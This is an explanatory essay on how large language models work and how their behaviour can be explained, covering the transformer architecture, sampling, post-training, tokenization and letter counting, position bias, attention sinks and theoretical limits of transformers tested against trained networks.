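# Explaining what large language models do: studying the architecture, varying the sampling, and experimenting on the internals

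## What is the disagreement about?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, each time calculating how probable every possible next piece is. The calculation depends on numbers, billions of them in a large model, that an automatic training process sets by working through enormous amounts of text. Engineers can print out all of these numbers and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. People disagree about how to find out. Some reason from the architecture, the fixed plan of operations that most current models share. Some vary the way they draw text from a model and watch how the results change. Others practise mechanistic interpretability, which involves tracing what one trained model computes and altering the numbers inside it. *Understanding LLMs*, an introduction to the field, likens this work more to biology or neuroscience than to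 computer science.

In December 2025 a user named auraham posted Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The guide explains the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and the comments on the post set out most of the dispute. One commenter, libraryofbabel, praised the guide but called it "a trap" to hope that studying the architecture closely would explain a model's behaviour. As late as 2023, libraryofbabel recalled, most people in the discussion had been sure, based on the architecture and the training method, that language models would never do well on novel programming or mathematics, and they were wrong. To explain such abilities, somebody would have to "poke at the weights" (the learned numbers) of a large current model, which libraryofbabel thought only interpretability researchers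 at the major laboratories could do. The one practical use libraryofbabel saw in studying the architecture was to learn hard facts, such as the limit on how much text a model can take in.

crystal_revenge, who used to do AI-related research, quoted the warning as an example of the magical thinking that holds the field back. On this view the big models show no surprising new phenomena at all. Companies train them to please users and to score well on benchmarks, and people have stopped looking under the hood. "Rip them open! Start playing around with the internals!" was the advice, along with messing about with sampling algorithms, and small open models are good enough to start on.

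These two commenters agree more than their tone suggests, since both want somebody to examine trained networks. They disagree about whether we can learn anything about the largest models from small public ones, and whether the largest models do anything that needs a new explanation.

Elsewhere in the thread, qoez argued that people who use language models at work don't need to know about the transformer, because experience with the output is a better guide to how models fail. roadside_picnic disagreed and proposed judging engineers' competence by whether they can implement speculative decoding, which speeds up generation with a second, smaller model. amelius called that "basic plumbing" that teaches the engineer nothing about how the reasoning works. roadside_picnic answered that anyone who can build the generation loop can also rewind a model's written reasoning, replace a step and see what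 happens to the result. amelius still disagreed, arguing that a person can know how a computer multiplies, by shifting and adding binary digits, and gain little insight into multiplication from it.

The comparison with multiplication is an argument against the claim that knowing the loop explains the model, but not against the experiment. Somebody who swaps out a reasoning step and gets a different answer has learnt something about that model, whether or not the code behind the swap explains anything. But roadside_picnic probably claimed too much in writing that such experiments show "exactly how the model is reasoning". A changed answer shows that the step mattered, but not what the network computed when it processed the step.

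### From a prompt to the next token

Judging any of this requires some idea of what happens inside the program. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces the process with the prompt "Data visualization empowers", using an interactive web page that runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the reader's browser. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Here they are "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Each token has a place in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and from this point on the network handles only numbers.

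*A Full Description of an LLM*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Llama might split the prompt differently, but suppose that it also gets four tokens. In a step called the embedding, the program looks up a vector, a list of 16,384 numbers, for each token. The lookup table has a vector for each of the 128,256 entries in the model's vocabulary, or about 2.1 billion numbers in total. These numbers are weights, which are learned in training and are the same for every text. The four vectors that the program fetches for this prompt, 65,536 numbers in all, are the first activations, and they exist only while the network processes this text.

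The vector at each token position then becomes a running total called the residual stream. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its result without overwriting what is already there. *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs, compares the stream to a sealed data structure that permits two operations. A component can add another vector to the stream, or it can measure how strongly the stream's vector points in some direction by multiplying matching entries and summing the products.

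Attention comes next, the only operation that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the head adds to its output. The head can't use later positions, because the network's task is to predict them. The Llama walkthrough includes an example that can be worked by hand. Let the query at "powers" be (−1, 1, −2), the key at "em" (1, 2, −1) and the key at "visualization" (−2, 1, 1). The query scores −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 against "em" and 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 against "visualization". Raising 2 to each score gives 8 and 2, so "em" gets a weight of 0.8 and "visualization" 0.2. If their values are (0, 3, 1, 2) and (2, −2, 0, 1), the head outputs (0.4, 2.0, 0.8, 1.8). Real heads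 use powers of *e* instead of 2, and much longer vectors. Llama computes 128 queries per position in every layer and matches them against 8 keys.

After attention, a feed-forward network works on each position separately. It expands the vector from 16,384 numbers to 53,248, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 16,384. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer, and Llama has 126 layers. The attention parts hold about 72 billion of the 405 billion weights, and most of the rest are in the feed-forward networks.

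At the end, the program converts the vector at the last position, "powers", into 128,256 raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one. This completes the forward pass, which is one run of the network.

The network has not yet chosen anything. A separate piece of code, the sampling algorithm, picks the next token. Usually it first divides the logits by a number called the temperature. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

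pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A low temperature increases the differences between the tokens' probabilities, and a high one reduces them. In an example from Cho and colleagues with five candidate tokens, "visualize" had a probability of 73% and "create" 16% at a low temperature. At a high temperature, the same logits produced probabilities of 22% and 21%. The code may also discard unlikely tokens before it samples one, keeping only the k most probable (top-k) or the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p (top-p). It then appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the process with the prompt now five tokens long.

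### Architecture, weights, training and sampling

People use "the model" to mean several different things, and separating them clarifies much of the quarrel on Hacker News. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher known for his teaching programs, wrote *microgpt* (2026), which shows them side by side in 200 lines of plain Python. The program learns to invent first names. One function contains the architecture, with the same sequence of embedding, attention, feed-forward network and logits as above. A table of 4,192 numbers contains the weights, which start out random. A training loop adjusts the weights, and a generation loop does the sampling.

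The training loop takes a name from a list of about 32,000 and runs the function on it letter by letter. At each letter it computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the letter that came next. It then works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one to lower it. The loss starts at about 3.3, the same as for blind guessing among 27 symbols (−log(1/27) ≈ 3.3). After 1,000 rounds, which take roughly a minute on a laptop, it is around 2.37. The probability given to the correct symbol has risen from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11, and the program now produces "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

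The function's code didn't change during that minute of training. The architecture was the same when the weights were random and the output was jumbled letters, so the architecture alone can't explain why the output now looks like names. It made the result possible because some setting of the 4,192 numbers yields name-like strings, and training found such a setting. This is the soundest version of libraryofbabel's warning, and it doesn't depend on forecasts about mathematics.

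The imbalance between code and weights grows with size. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a larger teaching project of Karpathy's that covers everything from training to a chat page in about 8,000 lines of code. A leading model has billions or trillions of weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (slots for weights), according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Kimi K3 and Llama are open-weight models, whose weights anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter, as AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* explains.

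An engineer who works on interpretability at Anthropic and writes Made of Bugs thinks of the architecture as the instructions of a very odd machine, and the weights as the data they operate on. On this view, interpretability is something like reverse-engineering a large program without its source code. Understanding the architecture, like having a manual for the processor, is essential for that work but doesn't show what the program is for.

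Many models share a design, so the design also cannot explain the differences between them. 0xkato's *How LLMs Actually Work* lists what differs between families such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, as far as their makers disclose it: the weights, the configuration (the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary) and the later stages of training. If two models have the same structure but one flatters its users more, the structure does not explain the difference.

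Even the people who design the components sometimes can't explain why they work. Llama's feed-forward networks use a formula called SwiGLU, which researchers found by trying variants to see which worked best. Their paper attributed its success to "divine benevolence". *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concludes from cases like this that the main reason to learn how transformers work is to see how little anybody knows. That seems too pessimistic about the architecture, since knowing it does settle some questions outright, but it is fair about the weights.

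### From predicting text to answering questions

Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot, and Karpathy describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same training procedure on curated conversations instead of the original documents. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

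The scores can come from people's preferences, usually through a second network that imitates those preferences. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead give the model problems with checkable answers and have a simple program mark them. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and libraryofbabel credited it with the leap in ability during 2025. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses the example of nanochat, whose code extracts the final number from the model's answer to a school-level word problem and scores it against the known solution. The paper says that such training pushes a model towards "genuine procedural understanding", but the method cannot guarantee this because the marking program checks only the final number.

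The usual algorithm compares a model's attempts at the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

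crystal_revenge refused to call any of this reinforcement learning, on the ground that the term used to mean learning by interaction with an environment, while these companies only fine-tune on data they have collected. For training on stored human ratings the complaint has some force. It fits checkable tasks badly, because there the model trains on text that it has itself just generated. crystal_revenge had a better point about benchmarks. Most benchmarks are also sets of problems with checkable answers, so a laboratory can train on near-copies of them, and a higher score may then reflect the practice more than any general ability.

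A single base model can be turned into several quite different products. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and publish the data and intermediate versions for every stage. From one 7-billion-parameter base model they made three kinds of model with the same architecture: a Think version, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a set of RL-Zero versions, which went straight to reinforcement learning. The base model is also less raw than the name suggests, since the late stages of its training already included instructions and examples of written-out reasoning. A commenter on Hacker News had noticed the same thing in other base models, which tend to produce neatly formatted quiz answers that look nothing like an ordinary web page.

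### Three tests of an explanation

With so many moving parts it is easy to produce an explanation that sounds technical and explains nothing. Three tests help to sort them.

An explanation should help people predict new cases. *Made of Bugs* says the purpose of interpretability is to find descriptions that people can understand and that help them predict what a model will do. Making the prediction has to take less work than running the model. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that doing Llama's arithmetic by hand to get its next token would take more than ten million years. Anyone who did so would predict the token perfectly but still not understand why Llama produced it.

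An explanation should also identify a change to the prompt, the sampling, the weights or the training data that would alter the behaviour, so that somebody can test it. It should also rule something out. Two commenters in the Hacker News thread started from the same features of the transformer and reached opposite conclusions about whether comments in code help a model, which suggests that those features, as the commenters used them, ruled out neither conclusion.

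microgpt is simple enough to try the tests on. Suppose somebody explains "karia" by the fact that the program trained on names. Then a list of city names in place of the first names should lead to invented cities, as Karpathy expects, while a different temperature should make the names more or less conventional without turning them into cities. The explanation also excludes name-like output from the random starting weights. Now suppose the explanation is that microgpt is a transformer that predicts the next token. That was equally true before training, when it produced gibberish.

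Karpathy's own explanation of why chatbots make false statements has a similar weakness. He attributes them to sampling, saying that the model produces what is statistically plausible and has no concept of truth. But a correct answer is also a plausible continuation, so we can't use his explanation to predict which questions a given model will get wrong, or to work out what to change so that it gets them right.

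## What does the architecture settle on its own?

Some facts about a language model are true before training begins and stay true throughout. They follow from the model's fixed sequence of operations, so anyone who knows that sequence can rely on them for a closed commercial model as well as for microgpt, provided the two share the design.

The architecture limits how much work a model does for each token. Llama runs the same 126 layers to finish a common phrase as to produce the last digit of a long multiplication, and changing the weights can't add another layer. Attention compares more keys as the text grows, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. To get more steps, the model has to write more tokens, because each one starts a new forward pass that can use the results of earlier passes. Theorists have derived formal limits from this on the tasks that a single pass can perform.

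Causal masking prevents each position from using information from later ones. In "the bank was steep", the network calculates all its vectors for "bank" without "steep" and doesn't revise them afterward, though later positions can combine information from both words. Similarly, if a user pastes in a contract and then asks a question, the vectors for the contract can't depend on the question. If the question comes first, they can, but whether this improves the answer depends on the weights.

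Text outside the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in, cannot affect the output. The architecture also limits what a model can keep from inside the window. An ordinary attention layer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its store grows with the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers instead compress everything so far into a store of fixed size. Those layers have the same amount of room for the model's full million-token window as for a thousand tokens.

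Softmax gives every token some probability, because exp(z) is greater than zero for any finite logit z. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest one gets at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Apart from rounding, training can't make a model rule out a token; only the sampling code can, by discarding it. But someone worried about a particular output needs to know how small its probability is, and that depends on the weights.

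### The softmax bottleneck

The output step has a less obvious limit. The network calculates each logit by multiplying its final vector, which has d numbers, with a vector that belongs to the token in question. Suppose we run n different texts and write their logits in a table, with a row for each text and a column for each token. If H contains the n final vectors and W the token vectors, the table is HWᵀ, and

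rank(HWᵀ) ≤ d.

The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be made by scaling and adding the others. Llama's table has 128,256 columns but a rank of at most 16,384. Turning the logits into log-probabilities can raise the rank by at most one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) concludes that if the true log-probabilities of a language form a table of rank greater than d + 1, no setting of the weights gets them all exactly right.

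A toy model shows how a small d limits the probabilities a model can produce. Let d be 1, and let the vocabulary be "red", "amber" and "green", with the token vectors 1, 0 and −1. If the final vector is the single number h, the logits are h, 0 and −h. "Red" is the most likely token when h is positive, and "green" when h is negative. The probability of "amber" is highest when h is zero, and even then it is only a third. The model therefore can't give "amber" a probability of 90%, even in a context where it comes next 90% of the time. Changing the token vectors doesn't remove the problem, because one of any three numbers lies between the other two or equals one of them, and the token with that number can never be more likely than both of the others.

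With d = 2, placing the token vectors on a circle avoids this particular problem, because a final vector that points at any one of them ranks that token first, however many tokens there are. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) makes the general point that the bottleneck restricts the exact probabilities but still lets a model rank any token first. A trained model could still have a token vector positioned so that the token never ranks first, but *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) found that this rarely happens.

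The effect on the probabilities may be modest too. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes a test comparing a transformer with the best possible table of the same rank. The table could approximate the text in the sample well, and the transformer did not do as well as the table. The bottleneck therefore can't account for all of the model's error, although nobody knows whether the result would hold for a much larger sample. *Lost in Backpropagation* instead examines the bottleneck's effect on training, when the correction signals must pass back through the same narrow layer.

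### Why counting letters is hard

Chatbots are known for miscounting the letters in a word, and the usual explanation is tokenization. Before training, developers build the vocabulary with a separate program, often using a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, joins the pair that occurs most often side by side in a large collection of text, and repeats this step many thousands of times. The resulting merges, applied in order, split any new text into tokens. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) illustrates this with the made-up word "abcd", which becomes "a" and "bcd" if the rule for joining b and c comes before the rule for joining c and d, and "ab" and "cd" if it comes after. Real vocabularies differ too. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude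 and five for Gemini or Grok.

The network receives only each token's number in the vocabulary, which contains no information about the token's letters. If somebody gave every token a new spelling and rewrote the training text to match, the network would receive the same numbers, and training would produce the same weights. Anything it learns about spelling must therefore come from which tokens tend to appear together.

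Sato and Sasano tested what those patterns contain. They trained a small GPT-style network on web text, then trained a much smaller network (a probe) to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the embeddings of GPT-J, a larger public model, it was right 84.0% of the time. Accuracy was 61.2% when they used whole words as tokens, and fell to 50.0% when they also gave every word a random but fixed spelling, as expected from the argument. Letters are easier to predict with real spelling because words with related meanings or grammatical roles tend to share letters, as English plurals share an *s*.

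The tokenizer also makes a token's usual neighbours a clue to its letters. If it merges b and c early, a token ending in b will seldom come just before one beginning with c. In text made of random letters, with merge rules the researchers designed, the probe still scored 62.4%. The score fell to 50.1% when they replaced the tokens at random, which destroyed the traces of the merge rules.

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that later layers reconstruct much of the spelling that the embeddings lack. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in a line, which it needs to predict where text of a fixed width will break. When they replaced the internal representation of the count at the end of a 42-character line with that of other counts, the model's prediction of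 a line break changed accordingly. So a network that receives only tokens can learn to count characters when counting helps it predict its training text.

Tokenization makes errors likely because the model doesn't receive a word's letters individually, but it explains fewer of the actual errors than people tend to assume. In *CharBench* (2025), models averaged 50.3% on tasks involving characters, and their success at counting depended much more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, although early layers encoded the count and later ones suppressed it.

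Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, separated counting from spelling by asking 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count, typically after 50 items and at best after 627. Claude Fable 5 was nearly always exact up to 317. Changing the separator could greatly affect the limit. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Letting models reason before they answered did not change the median limit. No letters were hidden inside tokens, so the failures must have another cause. The results also suggest that good current models can count far enough for any ordinary word.

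Hidden letters don't always explain a model's mistakes in counting letters. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode claimed that "seventeen" has three e's and stuck to that answer even after spelling the word correctly, letter by letter. Once the model had spelled the word out, hidden letters could hardly be the reason for the error. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model, which could have passed the question to a stronger one but didn't, so the video is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Tokenization does hurt performance, though. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that building spelling into the token embeddings improved models' results on standard benchmarks, most of which had no obvious connection with spelling.

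### Lost in the middle

Language models often use a fact better when it appears at the beginning or end of a long text than when it appears in the middle. Researchers have called this "lost in the middle" since 2023. It is a better argument for studying the architecture than letter counting is, because theorists have derived a U-shaped curve like this from the architecture alone.

In an untrained network the queries and keys are random, so each position attends about equally to itself and everything before it. With three tokens, after one layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and position 3 is a third of each. In the second layer, position 3 averages all three positions. Token 1's share is now (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%, token 2's is 28%, and token 3's is 11%. The first token has the largest share because it is part of every mixture. Wu, Wang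 and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network of attention layers alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

Real transformers don't behave like that, because the residual stream carries each position's own vector forward. If every layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from the average, then after two layers the vector at position 3 comes 32% from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from the third, so the second token has the least influence.

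Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked this out for any length and depth. In the limit of very long texts, attention alone gives a token at relative position x (near 0 at the beginning, 1 at the end) an influence of

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

after H layers. This is very large near the beginning and zero at the end, where the residual stream adds a spike. Chowdhury compared the full theory with a 24-layer version of the small open model Qwen2 that had random weights, measuring how far the final vector moved when each input changed slightly. The rank correlation was 0.99. After ordinary training the curve was still there, and the gap between its highest and lowest points had grown from about a hundredfold to a thousandfold.

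Most models also have a positional encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. It didn't change the curve in Chowdhury's untrained network, because the common RoPE method rotates queries and keys, and random ones stay random when rotated. But it can matter in trained models. Wu and colleagues showed that encodings which favour nearby tokens pull influence towards the end of the text, counteracting the mask. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined the mask, residual stream and encoding, and compared the result with the measured influence of tokens in 30 pairings of trained models and datasets. The average discrepancy was 0.09, against 0.62 for the theory without a residual stream. However, their calculation uses attention patterns and mixing strengths taken from the trained models, and they don't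 claim that every transformer must produce a U-shaped curve.

These derivations concern influence, meaning how strongly a token affects the output. As Chowdhury acknowledges, whether the model finds the right answer is a separate question. Training has a large effect on that. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to retrieve one of eight items. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early items and showed no U-shaped pattern. That pattern appeared only when the training data placed the answers at the first and last positions.

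In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) got a similar result with lists of 64 words. Networks trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and networks trained to recall only the last few words were better at recalling the latest ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled words at both ends of the list better than those in the middle, while a larger Llama model was almost perfect at every position. The mask still seems to matter for the early items, because T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not favor the beginning.

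More training can also shrink the dip. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the model Hunyuan-A13B had trouble with facts placed between 30% and 80% of the way through a long text, but much less after further training on long texts. The dip also isn't universal. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports no detectable U for rules placed at five positions in a file, though the test may have been too weak to find a small one. The mask and the residual stream tilt an untrained network towards the two ends of a text, and a positional encoding can strengthen the tilt towards the later end. These parts of the architecture don't determine how many questions a trained model gets wrong because the answer was in the middle.

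### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text and has no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of Llama 405B's attention went to the first token in a typical prompt.

The formula for attention suggests a reason. Softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later position can read it and attention never alters it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. If the first token's value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues found a head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B. It responds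 strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector. They think sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending into one another. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the effects spread much further through the network without the start marker.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which the model has to output an average at one marked position and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that a single layer of softmax attention can get arbitrarily close to a perfect solution only by putting nearly all its weight on a sink whenever it should output zero. When the researchers replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows all the weights to be zero, networks learned the task without a sink.

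If this is right, giving heads a way to output nothing should remove the sinks from real language models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a small gate that can shrink a head's output, and the sinks disappeared in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the share of attention on the first token in the larger model fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated design also scored 58.8 on a test with 128,000 tokens of text, compared with 31.7 without the gate. Kimi K3 now uses such gates.

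This is about the best result that reasoning from the architecture has produced. The reasoning explained a strange behaviour and suggested a change that should remove it, and the change worked at a realistic model size. But training also contributes to the sink. Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about a million parameters and removed almost the whole sink by changing only the training objective. Their conclusion that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not is too strong, because replacing softmax also removes the sink while the task stays the same. The sink seems to require both a rule that forces heads to assign all their attention weight and a task that often gives them nothing useful to assign it to.

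Their gated model did not reproduce the published effect, which is a reason to be careful with models this small. They also found that sinks and position bias changed independently, whereas Salvatore and colleagues eliminated the preference for early items by disrupting the sinks. It is therefore unclear whether removing sinks would help models use the middle of a long text.

### Can a model report on its earlier internal states?

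The architecture gives a language model access to information from its own earlier processing, though people sometimes argue that the model has only the text it has written to go on. The stored keys and values are computed from the residual stream, so a head in layer 50 that attends to an earlier token reads from what the network had computed about that token by layer 50, which may include conclusions that never appeared in the text.

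Later positions have only partial access to the computation at earlier ones. In Llama, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each for a token, or 2,048 numbers in total, compared with 16,384 in the residual stream. Layer 50 also can't read what layers 51 to 126 did at an earlier position; only later layers can. The program stores the keys and values to save time and could recalculate them from the text, so they are not a separate record. But recalculating them means running the network again, and the results include much that a reader wouldn't find in the text.

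Dai and Fan showed that models use this path. In open-weight models, they replaced the internal states at the last few items of a sequence with states from a sequence of a different length. The text stayed the same, but the model now carried forward the other sequence's count. In a tracking task, a similar swap changed the location a model assigned to an object.

Describing one's own states takes much more than carrying a count forward. The architecture allows a model asked why it chose a word to draw on the stored values, or to produce the kind of explanation that people give in its training text. In Landymore's story, ChatGPT's voice mode incorrectly told the user that it was running on GPT-6. To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see if the report changes with it.

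### Limits and permissions

Most statements about an architecture are either limits or permissions. A limit is a claim that no setting of the weights will make a model do something, such as give a token a probability of exactly zero. A permission is a claim that at least one setting will make a model do something, such as count characters or report an internal state. A limit applies with certainty to any given model with that architecture but leaves nearly all of its behaviour undetermined, and a permission doesn't even show that the model has the ability.

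Making a prediction from the architecture also requires assumptions about which settings training is likely to find. The work on attention sinks assumed that heads often have nothing useful to attend to and that training will find somewhere for them to put their attention weight. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither is part of the architecture, so researchers had to train networks to check them.

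## How well have theories of transformer limits predicted real models?

Theorists have tried to find general rules for which tasks a transformer can do, so that people can know before training one. Most of their theorems are about expressivity, which is whether some setting of the weights would let the architecture perform a task. Fewer are about learnability, which is whether training finds such a setting. Many experiments also test length generalization, or success on inputs longer than any in the training data. Success suggests that the network has learned a general method, because one that had only memorized the answers to short inputs would fail on long ones.

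### Parity, majority and retrieval

Three toy tasks show where the theories disagree. In parity, the network must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, as 1011 does. In majority, it must decide whether at least half of the bits are ones. In retrieval, it is given a string of letters, finds the previous occurrence of the final letter and outputs the letter that came after it. In "acbadca", the final letter is *a* and the previous *a* is in fourth place, so the answer is *d*.

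One attention head is enough to compute majority. If the head attends equally to every position, and the value is 1 for a one and 0 for a zero, its output is the fraction of ones. The feed-forward network then checks whether that fraction is at least a half.

The same fraction also determines the parity, but it is awkward to use because a tiny change in it reverses the answer. In a string of 256 bits, 128 ones give a fraction of 0.5 and 129 give about 0.504. As the fraction rises from 0 to 1, the correct answer switches 256 times. Some setting of the weights can still compute parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer with soft attention that does so. When the paper appeared, it was still unknown whether one layer would be enough.

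### What the formal models leave out

To prove theorems, researchers replace the transformer with something simpler, and the theories differ in what they simplify.

Some theories assume hard attention, in which each head reads only the best-matching position instead of a weighted mixture. If the heads can only look backwards, such networks recognize exactly the "star-free" patterns, which can depend on the order of symbols but not on counting in cycles, such as whether a count is odd or even. If the heads can look both ways, anything the network computes is in AC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in which each gate may have any number of inputs but the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. Neither kind of network can compute parity or majority, because a head that reads one position can't take an average.

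TC⁰ adds a gate that outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes majority trivial. Parity takes a few layers. For each odd number k, the circuit checks whether there are at least k ones but not k + 1, and a final OR gate combines the results. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that one pass of a real softmax transformer can't compute anything outside TC⁰, provided that its numbers have a realistic number of digits. These proofs give only an upper bound, so they don't show that a transformer can do every task inside TC⁰.

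C-RASP is a small programming language in which every program translates into a transformer. A program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, and it can add, subtract and compare these counts. One comparison is enough to compute majority, but no C-RASP program computes parity. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), C-RASP has become the standard tool for studying length generalization because of a theorem about an idealized learner that always chooses the simplest transformer consistent with the short examples. If a task has a C-RASP program, this learner would also get the long examples right. Real training isn't guaranteed to do the same. C-RASP also leaves out query-key matching, because its heads weight all earlier positions equally.

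The sensitivity theory is the only one of these about learning. Sensitivity is the number of bits in a typical input that would change the answer if flipped individually. For parity on 256 bits it is 256, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority it is about 13, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. In 2024 Hahn and Rofin showed that a network computing a highly sensitive function must also be sensitive to small changes in its weights. The weights that compute such a function therefore lie in narrow, isolated dips in the loss, which training can easily miss.

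*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers with random weights. On long enough inputs, nearly every such transformer has some strings for which no single bit flip changes its answer. Flipping any bit always changes parity, so nearly all of these transformers fail to compute it correctly. The sensitivity theory covers only functions of random bits, though, and low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the task.

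### Seven theories against trained networks

In October 2026, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared the predictions of seven theories with what networks do in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They included two theories not described above. MPC treats the positions as computers that exchange messages in rounds, and BAPO measures how much information must pass from the first part of a text to the rest. Neither limits what a position can compute from the information it has. The researchers applied each theory to 19 tasks and proved a prediction where the literature had none. The tasks included binary addition, matching brackets, looking up the symbol at a given place, and finding connections in a graph.

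They then ran three experiments. In the first, they trained four-layer transformers from scratch on strings of a single length, between 8 and 256, and tested them on new strings of that length. In the second, they trained on lengths from 8 to 32 and tested on lengths up to 256, using three network sizes, nine positional encodings and five runs of each combination. In the third, they prompted five pretrained models with a description of the task, three solved examples and an input of 8 to 128 elements. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with reasoning switched off.

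On most tasks they rescaled accuracy so that the best constant guess scored 0% and perfect accuracy scored 100%. A task counted as easy if at least one run, or one pretrained model, reached 90% at the longest length. This standard is generous. Sparse parity, in which the answer depends on two or three bits whose positions the network has to discover, counted as easy even though no more than one run in 25 succeeded at lengths of 64 and above.

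Transformers trained from scratch learned majority and got it right on strings eight times longer than those in training. They also learned retrieval, and with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding they could still do it at length 256. They failed at parity. None of the six expressivity theories predicts this pattern.

| Theory | Parity | Majority | Retrieval | Correct, same length | Correct, longer inputs | Correct, pretrained models |
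|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | hard | hard | easy | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | hard | hard | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | hard | easy | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | easy | hard | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
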